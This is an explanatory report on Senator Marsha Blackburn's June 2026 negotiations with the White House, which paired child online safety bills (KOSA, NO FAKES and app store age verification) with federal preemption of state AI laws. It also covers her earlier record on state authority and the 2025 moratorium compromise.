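# Sen. Marsha Blackburn's role in the June 2026 talks on child safety laws and federal preemption of state AI laws

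## What did the June 2026 talks propose to trade?

In June 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led negotiations with the White House over a package of federal technology bills. The White House wanted Congress to override some state laws on artificial intelligence. Blackburn wanted federal rules to protect children online, give people control over computer-generated copies of their voice and likeness, and make companies check their users' ages. The two sides discussed a trade in which the White House would support her bills and she would support an override of a kind she had helped to defeat a year earlier.

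The override mattered because states had already begun regulating AI. Congress had passed no general AI law, while Colorado, California, Utah and Texas had each set some rules for AI's use across the private sector, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), published during the talks, reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to in December 2025. Technology companies said a patchwork of state rules slowed them down and asked for a single federal set. Opponents of an override feared it would wipe out existing protections and put little in their place.

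### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails when the two conflict. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. According to *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, courts can also infer preemption if they find that nobody could obey both laws at once, or that the state law frustrates a federal aim, such as a uniform national system.

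The wording of a federal law determines how much room states keep to regulate AI. For example, a state might require chatbot companies to remind users under 18 every hour that they are talking to a machine, and Congress might then require the same reminder every three hours. The state can keep its hourly rule if the federal law is a floor, which lets states be stricter than Congress. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state rule no longer applies, and companies in every state have to remind children only every three hours. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, and it can come without any federal rule. Under a ten-year moratorium with no federal rule, the state could not enforce its hourly reminder, and children there might get no reminders for ten years.

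In a statute, the difference can depend on a single clause. A floor combines a preemption provision with a "savings clause" that spares stricter state laws, according to a Duke University guide (2022). ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the Clean Water Act as an example. Under the act, states may not allow more pollution than the federal standard, but they may and do allow less.

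In March 2026 Blackburn released a discussion draft of a national AI law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, and two days later the White House published its own framework for Congress. On child safety, her draft set a floor and the White House framework set a ceiling, according to Mitchell (2026) in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*, a report for the conservative news site the Daily Signal. Any bargain between them therefore had to settle whether federal child safety rules would be a floor or a ceiling, as well as which bills to include.

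It also had to attract Democrats. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to vote for cloture, which ends debate, and Republicans held fewer than 60 seats. Budget measures can pass by simple majority through reconciliation, but when Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into a reconciliation bill in 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

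That left the ordinary legislative route, where preemption would have to be combined with other measures to pass. Jon Schweppe, an adviser at the conservative American Principles Project who attended one of the June meetings, said in Politico's *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026) that White House officials understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption" and were trying to assemble something that could win 60 votes.

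### Blackburn's offer

Blackburn was well placed to put such a package together. She had campaigned for years for children's online safety, and PBS called her "instrumental" in stopping the 2025 attempt to restrain the states. She served in the Tennessee state senate from 1999 to 2003 and in the US House of Representatives from 2003 to 2019, and won her US Senate races in 2018 and 2024, according to SuperTalk's *Mississippi native Marsha Blackburn wins GOP nomination for Tennessee governor* (2026). She is the first woman to represent Tennessee in the Senate. During the June talks she was also running for governor, and she won the Republican primary in August, according to WPLN's *Blackburn wins GOP race for Tennessee governor*.

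News of the talks came out on Monday, 8 June, when Axios reported that the White House was negotiating the preemption of "some" state AI laws in exchange for its support of technology bills that members of Congress wanted. A spokesperson for Blackburn said that she was "spearheading the negotiation with the White House to finalize legislative text" of what her office called an AI preemption package. Politico published the same statement three days later and attributed it to Audrey Cook.

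Cook listed three components. The first was the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to minors from the platforms' design. House Republicans had removed this requirement, called a duty of care, from their version. The second was the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of their voice or appearance. The third was "age verification requirements". Cook did not name a bill for these.

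Cook said these would protect "kids, creators, and communities". Blackburn usually adds conservatives, who in her view are censored by AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, that the reports did not mention conservatives. The omission may mean she had already given something up, or only that a spokesperson was summarising.

Cook was more careful in describing the other half of the trade, the preemption. She told Politico that the package would only keep states from "legislating on the same subject matter addressed in the package" and was "not blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". That is much narrower than a moratorium, which would block state AI laws whether or not Congress had dealt with their subject.

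Read literally, though, Cook's formula would bar states from legislating at all on the same subject as Congress, whereas a floor would let them pass stricter laws. If the draft matched the formula, Blackburn had moved some way from her position in the spring. One sentence from a spokesperson is weak evidence for that, and a savings clause could have changed the effect completely.

The phrase "same subject matter" can also be read broadly or narrowly. The hourly chatbot reminder in the invented example would share a subject with KOSA if that subject is children's safety online, but probably not if it is the design of social media platforms. What a state stood to lose depended on how the drafters settled such questions, and on 17 June child safety advocates were still waiting to see the language.

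### The three-year figure

Axios reported a three-year limit on preemption not in Blackburn's package but in a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It mentioned the draft to argue that their bill was no longer the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, which credits Axios for its account of the negotiations, instead says Blackburn's package "would block state AI regulation for three years".

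The three-year term belongs to the House draft. Two reports from 4 June, four days before the Blackburn talks became public, describe it as part of that draft: Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, which covers both proposals, attributes the three-year term to Obernolte and Trahan and describes Blackburn's preemption only by subject matter.

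The Next Web probably misread a sentence in Axios' report that lists three features of the Obernolte-Trahan bill: the three-year preemption, a formal legal basis for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a duty on certain developers to address risks before they release a model. The Next Web assigns all three to Blackburn's package. It also places the 99–1 vote of July 2025 "earlier this year". Blackburn's office never publicly said how long her preemption would last, and neither did Axios when it restated the terms on 24 June in *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), so it is unknown whether it would ever have expired. Her preemption would have covered fewer laws than the House draft's, but would have outlasted it if it had no end date.

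### The White House meetings

On the day the news came out, White House officials met representatives of four groups whose support they would need, to gauge their views. The groups, which work on children's safety or sexual abuse, were the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, took part, along with staff from the offices of Melania Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Politico attributed this list to five unnamed people, and Schweppe confirmed on the record that he was there.

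Officials also met technology companies that Monday to find out whether they would accept preemption and child safety rules together. Three unnamed people told Politico about those meetings, but only one listed the companies as Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. The companies declined to comment or did not reply.

All four wanted preemption, but not all of them wanted what came with it. The most contentious part was a bill that Blackburn's spokesperson had not named, the App Store Accountability Act by Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican. It would make app stores and app developers verify the ages of their users. Apple and Google, which run the two large app stores, opposed it. Meta had lobbied for it, presumably because it could move some of the responsibility for children's safety from Meta to the stores. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved a version in March by only 26 votes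 to 23, as Fortune (2026) reported.

According to Politico's sources, the White House asked the child safety groups whether they would support a package containing KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act. The latter, Lee's bill, is probably what Cook meant by "age verification requirements". *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 17 June 2026) supports that reading. It cites two unnamed sources for a list that matches Cook's, except that it has the App Store Accountability Act in place of age verification.

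Schweppe said that officials presented the proposal as "a baseline" that negotiations would add to. The advocates asked them to add the GUARD Act, which would require chatbot companies to verify ages and would bar minors from AI "companions". Schweppe thought the officials were receptive. It is a little surprising that the advocates had to ask, since Blackburn had told Mitchell in April that her red lines were the Senate version of KOSA and the GUARD Act, and her own March draft contained both. As of 17 June, outside groups were still pressing for the talks to include the GUARD Act, along with the SCREEN Act, which would require pornography sites to check ages.

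The same report contains the most detailed account of what the White House proposed. Its sources, again unnamed, said that officials went through five points: one on KOSA, two on the preemption of state AI laws, and two on app stores and app developers. The NO FAKES Act does not appear among them, possibly because digital replicas were not the main focus of the groups in the room.

The two preemption points are harder to reconcile with what Blackburn's office was saying. They covered state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act, which fits Cook's description. According to Mitchell's sources, they also covered state social media protections in general, such as age verification and parental consent, and state versions of the GUARD Act. If those sources were right, states would have lost their chatbot laws for children under a package that did not yet include the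 federal chatbot bill. Schweppe gave a similar but less far-reaching account on the record, saying the advocates felt that the proposal would override most state rules on child safety and technology, which they would accept only if strong federal rules on the same topics replaced them.

The scope of preemption was the main issue for conservative critics, many of whom did not object to preemption itself. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that preemption should always match the scope of the federal protections a bill provides. He said some people in the White House wanted far more than that, and that his side would oppose a bill that gave it to them. On this view, Congress can fairly override a state law that it replaces, but it should not override state laws on other matters in exchange for protecting children.

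The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours preemption, also objected to the pairing. Its policy manager Ash Johnson, quoted in Biometric Update, argued that Congress should pass preemption by itself because the children's and digital replica bills were still under debate and had flaws that would hinder innovation. She may have been right about the flaws, but her advice is tactically weak because preemption by itself had already lost a vote 99 to 1.

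### How firm the offer was

Mitchell wrote on 17 June that Blackburn would "soon introduce" a bill containing "her deal with the White House", but the evidence did not support the word "deal". A White House official told Politico that the Monday meetings were "pre-decisional", that "nothing was agreed to", and that the administration had no position on the proposals. The Daily Signal reported the same denial, though it also described a deal. Officials often make such denials to keep their options open, and Biometric Update mentions reports that the White House offices at the meeting had expressed support for the bills. No named White House official confirmed or denied an agreement in these reports.

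Little of this is on the record, and most of what is comes from one side. Blackburn's office confirmed that she was leading the negotiation, named the components and described the preemption as limited. Schweppe confirmed one meeting and the general shape of the proposal presented to him. Only unnamed sources described the companies' attendance, the five points and the broader preemption of state children's laws. Politico and the Daily Signal agree closely on who met the child safety groups, so that part is fairly reliable, but only the Daily Signal reported the five points.

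While the offer was still tentative, Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA. The change came on 16 June, according to a statement by the digital rights group Fight for the Future quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*. The group linked it to reports that KOSA would be packaged with preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, both of which Meta had lobbied for. The White House took Meta's change as a sign that the trade could work. But an advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that a version Meta could accept was probably one the advocate would not want.

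The plan needed Democratic votes, but Democrats had shown little interest. Trahan, who had just backed a preemption draft of her own, told Politico that everything she had heard about Blackburn's effort "sounded partisan" and that it had no chance of passing. Schweppe thought the White House's involvement had sharply raised the odds, but he did not know whether Democrats would vote for any package with preemption, or whether Republicans would vote for one without it. By 24 June, Axios was reporting resistance from lawmakers, advocates and some administration officials.

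## What had Blackburn campaigned for before the fight over state AI laws?

Blackburn had worked for years on both bills her office named in June. She and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced KOSA in 2022, and she was one of four senators who released a first draft of the NO FAKES Act in 2023. Her support for state authority was less consistent. In 2014 she defended state laws against a federal agency, citing states' rights, but in 2017 she proposed overriding every state law on the privacy of internet users' data.

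### How KOSA's duty of care works

KOSA regulates how platforms are built. The version under discussion in June, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), covers social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that people under 17 use or are reasonably likely to use. It exempts email, schools, libraries, nonprofit organisations and news sites, among others. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time does not obviously fit any covered category, which may be why child safety groups also asked the White House for the GUARD Act.

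The duty of care applies to "design features", meaning any part of a platform that encourages minors to visit more often, stay longer or do more. The bill's examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, push alerts, rewards for time spent, in-game purchases, filters that alter a person's appearance, and recommendations based on personal data. A company must take reasonable care, when it creates and runs such features, to prevent and mitigate a fixed list of harms:

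- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
- depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose them and they relate to compulsive use
- compulsive use itself
- physical violence, and harassment severe enough to affect a major part of a child's life
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, cannabis, alcohol or gambling
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

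The company is responsible only if a reasonable person would agree that it could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributed to it. Suppose a video app sends alerts through the night, and the company's own research links the alerts to 15-year-olds who cannot stop checking their phones and lose sleep. Alerts are a design feature, and compulsive use that disrupts sleep is a listed harm. The research makes the harm foreseeable and suggests that the alerts contribute to it. The company would then have to take reasonable steps, such as turning off night-time alerts for teenagers, but it would not have to guarantee that no teenager ever overused the app.

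Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, could enforce this duty. State attorneys general could sue over other parts of the bill, but they could not use a breach of the duty of care as grounds for a case under state law. The enforcement section does not give parents a right to sue.

The other parts are more specific. When a platform knows that a user is a minor, it would have to offer controls over who can contact the child, how long the child spends on the service and whether an algorithm picks what the child sees. It would have to set these to the most protective level by default. Parents would get tools to limit purchases and screen time. Platforms with more than ten million monthly US users would have ten days to answer a report of harm to a child, and smaller ones would have 21. A separate title would let users of any age switch off recommendations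 that rely on data they did not knowingly provide.

### From the first bill to the 2025 text

KOSA grew out of hearings that Blumenthal and Blackburn held in 2021 as the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee. Their best-known witness was Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked the company's research on how Instagram affected teenagers. The two senators introduced the bill in February 2022, but that Congress ended without a vote on it, and they reintroduced it in 2023.

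Blackburn and the other sponsors made their most important change to KOSA in February 2024, when they left enforcement of the duty of care to the FTC alone and tied the duty more closely to design features. Earlier drafts had let state attorneys general enforce it, and LGBT groups feared that conservative officials would use it against material for gay and transgender teenagers. After the change, several of the groups, including GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, dropped their opposition.

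On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA, together with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3. The three opponents were Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mike Lee of Utah. Wyden, a Democrat, feared that a future administration could use the bill to pressure companies to censor information for gay and transgender people and information about reproductive health. Lee's own App Store Accountability Act was later part of the June 2026 talks, along with KOSA.

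The bill then failed in the House, even though a House Republican, Gus Bilirakis of Florida, had drafted a companion bill with a duty of care, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a narrower version in September 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson said he was worried about free speech and never brought it to the floor. In December Blackburn and Blumenthal tried to win the House over with new speech protections negotiated with Elon Musk's company X. Johnson did not change his position, and the bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

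The sponsors reintroduced KOSA on 14 May 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Republican and Democratic leaders in the Senate, joined them as sponsors. That summer EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, wrote in *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* that the bill faced "an uncertain future", although it might again attract support from both parties. Almost every senator had supported Blackburn's bill but the House would not pass it, so she had good reason to want the White House's help with House Republicans. The dispute was still over the duty of care, which House Republicans would later drop from their own version.

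### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would make control over digital replicas a property right. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the proposal most fully. Blackburn and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, prepared that text for the Senate Judiciary Committee during the talks with the White House. The committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on 18 June, according to Donaldson (2026) in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight.

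People could license the right but could not sell it outright while alive. A living adult's licence could last no more than ten years and would have to describe the intended uses. A licence for someone under 18 would need a court's approval and would end after five years or on the person's 18th birthday, whichever came first. After death, the right would pass to heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they kept using the voice or likeness in public.

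Making an unauthorised replica available to the public would create liability. So would distributing a tool whose main purpose is to copy specific, identifiable people without permission, or marketing a tool for that purpose. An app sold for cloning one singer's voice would probably break the law, while a general music generator would not, even if some users made it imitate the same singer.

A person who posts a replica is liable only if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. A platform that hosts other people's uploads is liable only if it has received a formal notice or court order, or has deliberately avoided receiving one. Damages start at $5,000 per work for an individual and $25,000 for a platform that has made a good-faith effort to comply. They can reach $750,000 per work for a platform that has not. A victim who can prove larger losses can claim those instead.

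Most disputes would begin with a takedown request. A singer who found a fake song on a video site would send the site a signed notice identifying the recording. The notice would also state a good-faith belief that the recording was unauthorised and that none of the law's exemptions applied. The site would have to remove the song as soon as feasible and tell the uploader. It would also have to remove later uploads that matched the song's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file.

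The uploader could answer with a counter-notice but would have to sign it in front of a notary. If the singer did not sue, the site could put the song back after 14 days. Donaldson describes the song's return as automatic, but under the text it happens only if the site "opts to" restore the material, so a cautious site could leave a lawful recording offline for good.

The bill exempts replicas in news and sports coverage, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless viewers would wrongly think the person had taken part. None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas. Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions have separate exemptions.

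### Nashville and the ELVIS Act

The NO FAKES Act also serves the music industry in Blackburn's state, Tennessee. According to *PHOTOS*, a 2024 press release from the Tennessee Office of the Governor, music accounts for more than 61,617 jobs in the state and $5.8 billion of its economic output. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025, Blackburn mentioned Tennessee's "rich music history" in a statement that Senator Amy Klobuchar's office published. The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, back the bill.

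Tennessee had already acted in March 2024, when Governor Bill Lee signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. Both houses of the legislature had passed it unanimously, according to Rothman (2024) in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*. The state had long given people rights over the commercial use of their names and likenesses, but not their voices, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained. The new law added voices, including simulated ones.

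The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) also went beyond advertising. It allows lawsuits against anyone who publishes a person's voice or likeness, or distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, if they know the person has not authorised it. The law exempts news, commentary, satire and similar uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

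The NO FAKES Act closely resembles Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Both target people who publish fakes and people who supply tools for making them, and both let a record company with an exclusive contract sue on its artist's behalf. Bart Herbison, who heads the Nashville Songwriters Association International, said in a release from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), that the federal bill "emulates the ELVIS ACT" and would extend its tools to the whole country. The bill's main addition is its takedown system. The ELVIS Act lets artists sue but contains no procedure for getting a fake song removed without going to court.

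The NO FAKES Act had support well beyond the music industry, with OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok and IBM among the supporters listed in the same release. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, said the White House's AI framework had recommended the bill. If so, it was probably the easiest part of Blackburn's package for the White House to accept. KOSA was better known to the public but had stronger opponents.

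### Objections on speech and privacy

KOSA's critics come from both left and right. They include digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future; NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google; and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. They mainly argue that a platform's design cannot be separated from the speech it carries. A recommendation system is a design feature under the bill. To keep it from contributing to eating disorders, a company has to decide which posts to stop recommending. Software cannot reliably tell a post that encourages anorexia from one by a teenager recovering from it, so a company that fears the FTC may suppress both.

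Blackburn's own remarks in a 2023 video from the Family Policy Alliance, a conservative Christian group, gave the critics some support. She named protecting children from transgender influence as a priority and then moved on to KOSA. Her staff said she had been discussing two separate issues and that people were taking the video out of context.

The sponsors responded in the bill itself, which does not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for anything or from reaching resources on preventing the listed harms. It also bars the government from enforcing the duty of care on the basis of users' viewpoints. These clauses protect well against an official who openly targets one side's opinions. They do less to prevent companies from removing too much out of caution, because the search exception does not cover what an algorithm recommends and the viewpoint clause restrains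 only the government. It is hard to predict how much companies would remove, since the bill also limits the duty to harms that are foreseeable and that a feature contributes to.

Privacy critics expect companies to demand identity documents or face scans from everyone, because a platform that must treat minors differently has to know which users are minors. The sponsors reply that the bill expressly does not require platforms to verify ages or to collect age data they do not already collect. That is correct, but a platform can be held to "know" a user's age if the circumstances make it obvious, so some would probably check ages anyway to protect themselves.

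KOSA's defenders could point out that the bill did not mandate age checks, but Blackburn weakened this reply in June 2026, when her office proposed passing the bill together with "age verification requirements". People who had accepted KOSA because it did not require age checks would have had to reconsider.

Critics of the NO FAKES Act worry most about its takedown system. A platform risks thousands of dollars in damages for leaving up a fake, but almost nothing for removing a lawful parody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in 2025 that the bill would push platforms towards automated filters that cannot recognise satire. The version it criticised, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025), let the target of a false notice sue but provided no counter-notice process.

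The sponsors responded in 2026 by adding one. The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) calls this the most significant change to the bill and suggests it might help the bill get out of committee, which it may have done. The sponsors also required complainants to state that they believe no exemption applies. A knowingly false notice or counter-notice can cost the sender $25,000 or more.

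To file a counter-notice, the uploader has to visit a notary, give an address, telephone number and email address, and agree to be sued in federal court. The platform then passes a copy to the complainant, so an anonymous satirist who mocks a powerful person would have to identify themselves to that person to have any chance of getting a video back.

A complainant can also learn an uploader's identity without a counter-notice, by asking a court clerk to subpoena the platform. The complainant, who may be the person the video mocked, must swear to use the information only to protect rights under the act. Donaldson reports that some senators on the committee still had First Amendment concerns when they let the bill through, and agreed to work with its sponsors before it reached the floor.

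### Her record on state authority

Blackburn defended the states most clearly in a fight over city-owned internet services. By 2014, about 20 states had limited cities' right to sell broadband. Tennessee law stopped Chattanooga's public utility from offering internet service outside its own area. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering whether to override such laws, and Route Fifty's *House Votes to Save Bans on City Internet Service* (2014) named Tennessee as a likely first target.

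Blackburn, then in the House, proposed amending a spending bill to bar the FCC from using its funds to stop 20 named states from applying their own laws. "I strongly believe in states' rights," she told the House on 15 July, according to the Congressional Record (2014). She argued that state legislatures answered to voters and were closer to the people than the FCC's chairman, and that Washington was wrong to assume it knew best.

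The House adopted the amendment 223 to 200. Roll Call's *Parties Spar Over Municipal Broadband Issues* (2014) reported that only four Republicans voted against it, one of them Chuck Fleischmann, whose district includes Chattanooga. When the FCC overrode the Tennessee and North Carolina laws in 2015, Blackburn introduced a bill declaring that the agency had no power to do so.

Her opponents also claimed to be defending local government. The Benton Foundation's *House moves to reign in FCC powers* quotes José Serrano, a New York Democrat, asking what had happened to "localism or local control". The head of Chattanooga's utility told Vice that communities should be able to decide their own broadband future. Blackburn was protecting states' power to overrule their cities. That is consistent with states' rights in the constitutional sense, but it fits less well with her argument that government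 works best when close to the people.

She also said in the speech that if the country ever needed a national standard, "that debate should be held by Congress, not the FCC". She objected to an unelected agency overriding the states but left open the possibility of Congress doing so, a distinction that later became important.

In May 2017, weeks after leading the House in repealing the FCC's privacy rules for internet providers, Blackburn introduced a bill with privacy rules for both those providers and online services such as Facebook. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BROWSER Act of 2017* (2017) would have required companies to get users' permission before using sensitive data, such as their browsing history, and to let users opt out of other uses. The FTC would have enforced the rules. No state or city could have continued to "adopt, maintain, enforce" any law on the privacy of user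 information held by these companies.

The bill set a ceiling that states could not exceed, and it would have displaced state laws on children's data as well, because its definition of sensitive data included information about children under 13. In a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2017), consumer groups welcomed Blackburn's interest in an opt-in standard but objected to overriding state and local laws. They also pointed out that the bill gave the FTC no power to write detailed rules, which would have left nobody able to fill any gaps Congress left.

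Blackburn repeated the proposal when she reached the Senate. In remarks her office published as *Senator Blackburn Introduces BROWSER Act in the Senate* (2019), she said some states and even cities were "adding more complexity to the problem" with their own privacy rules. She wanted "one set of rules and one regulator for the entire internet ecosystem" because digital commerce crosses state lines. Technology companies later made almost the same argument against state AI laws.

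Her positions in 2014 and 2017 do not strictly contradict each other, because someone can believe that Congress may set national rules but an agency acting alone may not. But that principle only covers who in Washington may override a state, not when they should. Most of what she said in 2014 about states knowing their own needs would have applied equally well to state privacy laws.

Her later bills also suggest that she decided case by case how much room to leave the states, depending on the subject and what she wanted the federal law to achieve. KOSA would let states protect minors more strictly than Congress does, while the NO FAKES Act would block most new state laws on digital replicas but spare older ones such as Tennessee's. A few bills over a decade cannot prove a motive, and sponsors often accept preemption clauses to win support. Still, she had already been willing to override state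 technology laws when Congress replaced them with a federal standard she liked.

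## Why did Blackburn abandon the 2025 moratorium compromise?

In May 2025 House Republicans voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal standard to replace the state laws. Blackburn opposed the plan in June. On Sunday 29 June, she agreed to a five-year version that was supposed to spare the state laws she cared about most. Late the next evening she abandoned the agreement, and a few hours later she led the vote that removed the moratorium. She never explained the reversal in detail. The order of events suggests that she yielded to critics who argued that the exemptions she had won would fail in court.

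### From a ban to a funding condition

The ban was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were passing the bill through reconciliation, so its provisions had to affect the budget directly. A plain ban on state laws has no such effect, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money, The Texas Tribune explained. States that wanted the money would have to stop regulating AI for ten years.

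The Senate version formally let states refuse the moratorium, but whether they could afford to do so depended on how much federal money was at stake. Cruz first attached the condition to a $42 billion federal programme for extending broadband, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a reconciliation bill may contain, asked him to rewrite it. Cruz then offered states access to a new $500 million fund.

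A large state such as California could probably have given up its share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but few states could have given up their share of $42 billion. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole in the new text still put the whole $42 billion at risk. Cruz's side maintained that only the new fund was at risk.

Blackburn publicly opposed the provision while negotiating over it in private. On 18 June, she and Cantwell held a press briefing opposing it with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). A week later, she wrote to John Thune, the Republican majority leader, asking him to remove it from the bill. Axios reported that Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky also signed the letter.

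In the same week, though, she proposed to Cruz a shorter moratorium that would exempt certain state laws. Her office announced on 27 June that these talks had failed and that she would offer an amendment to remove the provision. So even before the compromise, she had been willing to accept a pause on state AI laws if the terms were right.

### What the compromise exempted

Two days later Cruz agreed to terms close to those Blackburn had asked for. The moratorium would last five years and remain a condition of access to the $500 million, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. It would exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, unfair or deceptive practices, and people's rights over their name, image, voice and likeness. Blackburn dropped her plan to remove the provision and said in a statement to Axios (2025) that she was pleased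 with the exemptions, which would avoid undoing the progress made by "states like Tennessee".

Blackburn had given up a lot for the exemptions. States that took the federal money could not have enforced other AI laws for five years, and Congress would not have had to pass anything in return. She said she looked forward to working with Cruz "in the coming months" on KOSA and a law giving consumers more power over their data, but the compromise did not depend on either.

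The exemptions were also weaker than the summary suggested. Cantwell's staff published the exemption clause in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. The clause exempted any "generally applicable law or regulation", meaning roughly a law, such as a ban on fraud, that applies to people whether or not they use AI. It listed Blackburn's categories as examples of such laws, along with "a body of common law", the rules judges have developed through their decisions.

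A condition after the list caused most of the trouble. To qualify, a law had to be one that may address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, in order to "reasonably effectuate" the law's broader purpose.

 In the version that Cantwell's staff published, no comma separates this phrase from "common law", and the punctuation turned out to matter.

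If the phrase applied only to common law, child safety laws would be exempt whatever burden they placed on AI, but if it applied to the whole list, they would have to pass the burden test too. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, adopts the second reading, partly because of a comma before the phrase, which Cantwell's staff may have dropped in copying. It also argues that common law is general by nature and would rarely burden AI disproportionately, so a test that covered only common law would have had little effect.

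### How a child safety law could lose its exemption

A hypothetical state law requiring chatbots to give children hourly reminders would fall into a listed category because it is a child online safety law. But it would apply only to chatbots, so a company could argue that it is not "generally applicable." Cantwell's staff made the same argument about laws that require chatbots to identify themselves.

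The legislature could anticipate the problem and rewrite the law to cover every online service that holds conversations with children, requiring each to tell them hourly if no human is writing the replies. The law would then be general in form, but AI systems would bear the whole burden. A homework helpline staffed by teachers would have nothing to do, while a chatbot company would have to work out which users are minors, time their sessions and interrupt them. On Arnold and Bullock's reading, that probably makes the law disproportionate, and a state that had taken the money could not enforce it for five years.

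The state could reply that showing a line of text every hour is a small burden and proportionate to the aim of protecting children. But the condition ruled out burdens that were undue *or* disproportionate, so a small burden could still fail. It also didn't specify what a burden should be proportionate to. A court might compare the burden with the law's benefits, which would help the state, or with the burden on services that do not use AI, which would help the company. Most laws that legislatures had written with AI in mind would fail the second comparison.

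Arnold and Bullock thought that any company facing enforcement of a state law could probably make this argument in a lawsuit to stop it. Cantwell's staff expected social media companies to use the condition against state laws on addictive feeds, because the algorithms that choose what children see are automated decision systems. KOSA also addresses addictive feeds, so Blackburn's compromise could have blocked state laws with the same purpose as her own bill.

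Arnold and Bullock also concluded that the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law on voice and likeness, would probably lose its protection because almost all of its effects would fall on AI companies. Tennessee had a somewhat better case than they allowed, because the older state law that the act extended covers ordinary photographs in advertisements as well as digital replicas. But the act's provision on voice-cloning software would have been much harder to defend as general.

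Supporters of the moratorium read the clause differently. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the bill already exempted generally applicable laws and that the new wording only named some of them. It expected states to abuse the exemption by presenting AI regulations as general laws. That could well have happened, but R Street did not explain what purpose the burden condition served if it did not narrow the exemption. Even if courts had eventually agreed with R Street, states might have spent much of the five years in litigation.

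### What she meant by "until"

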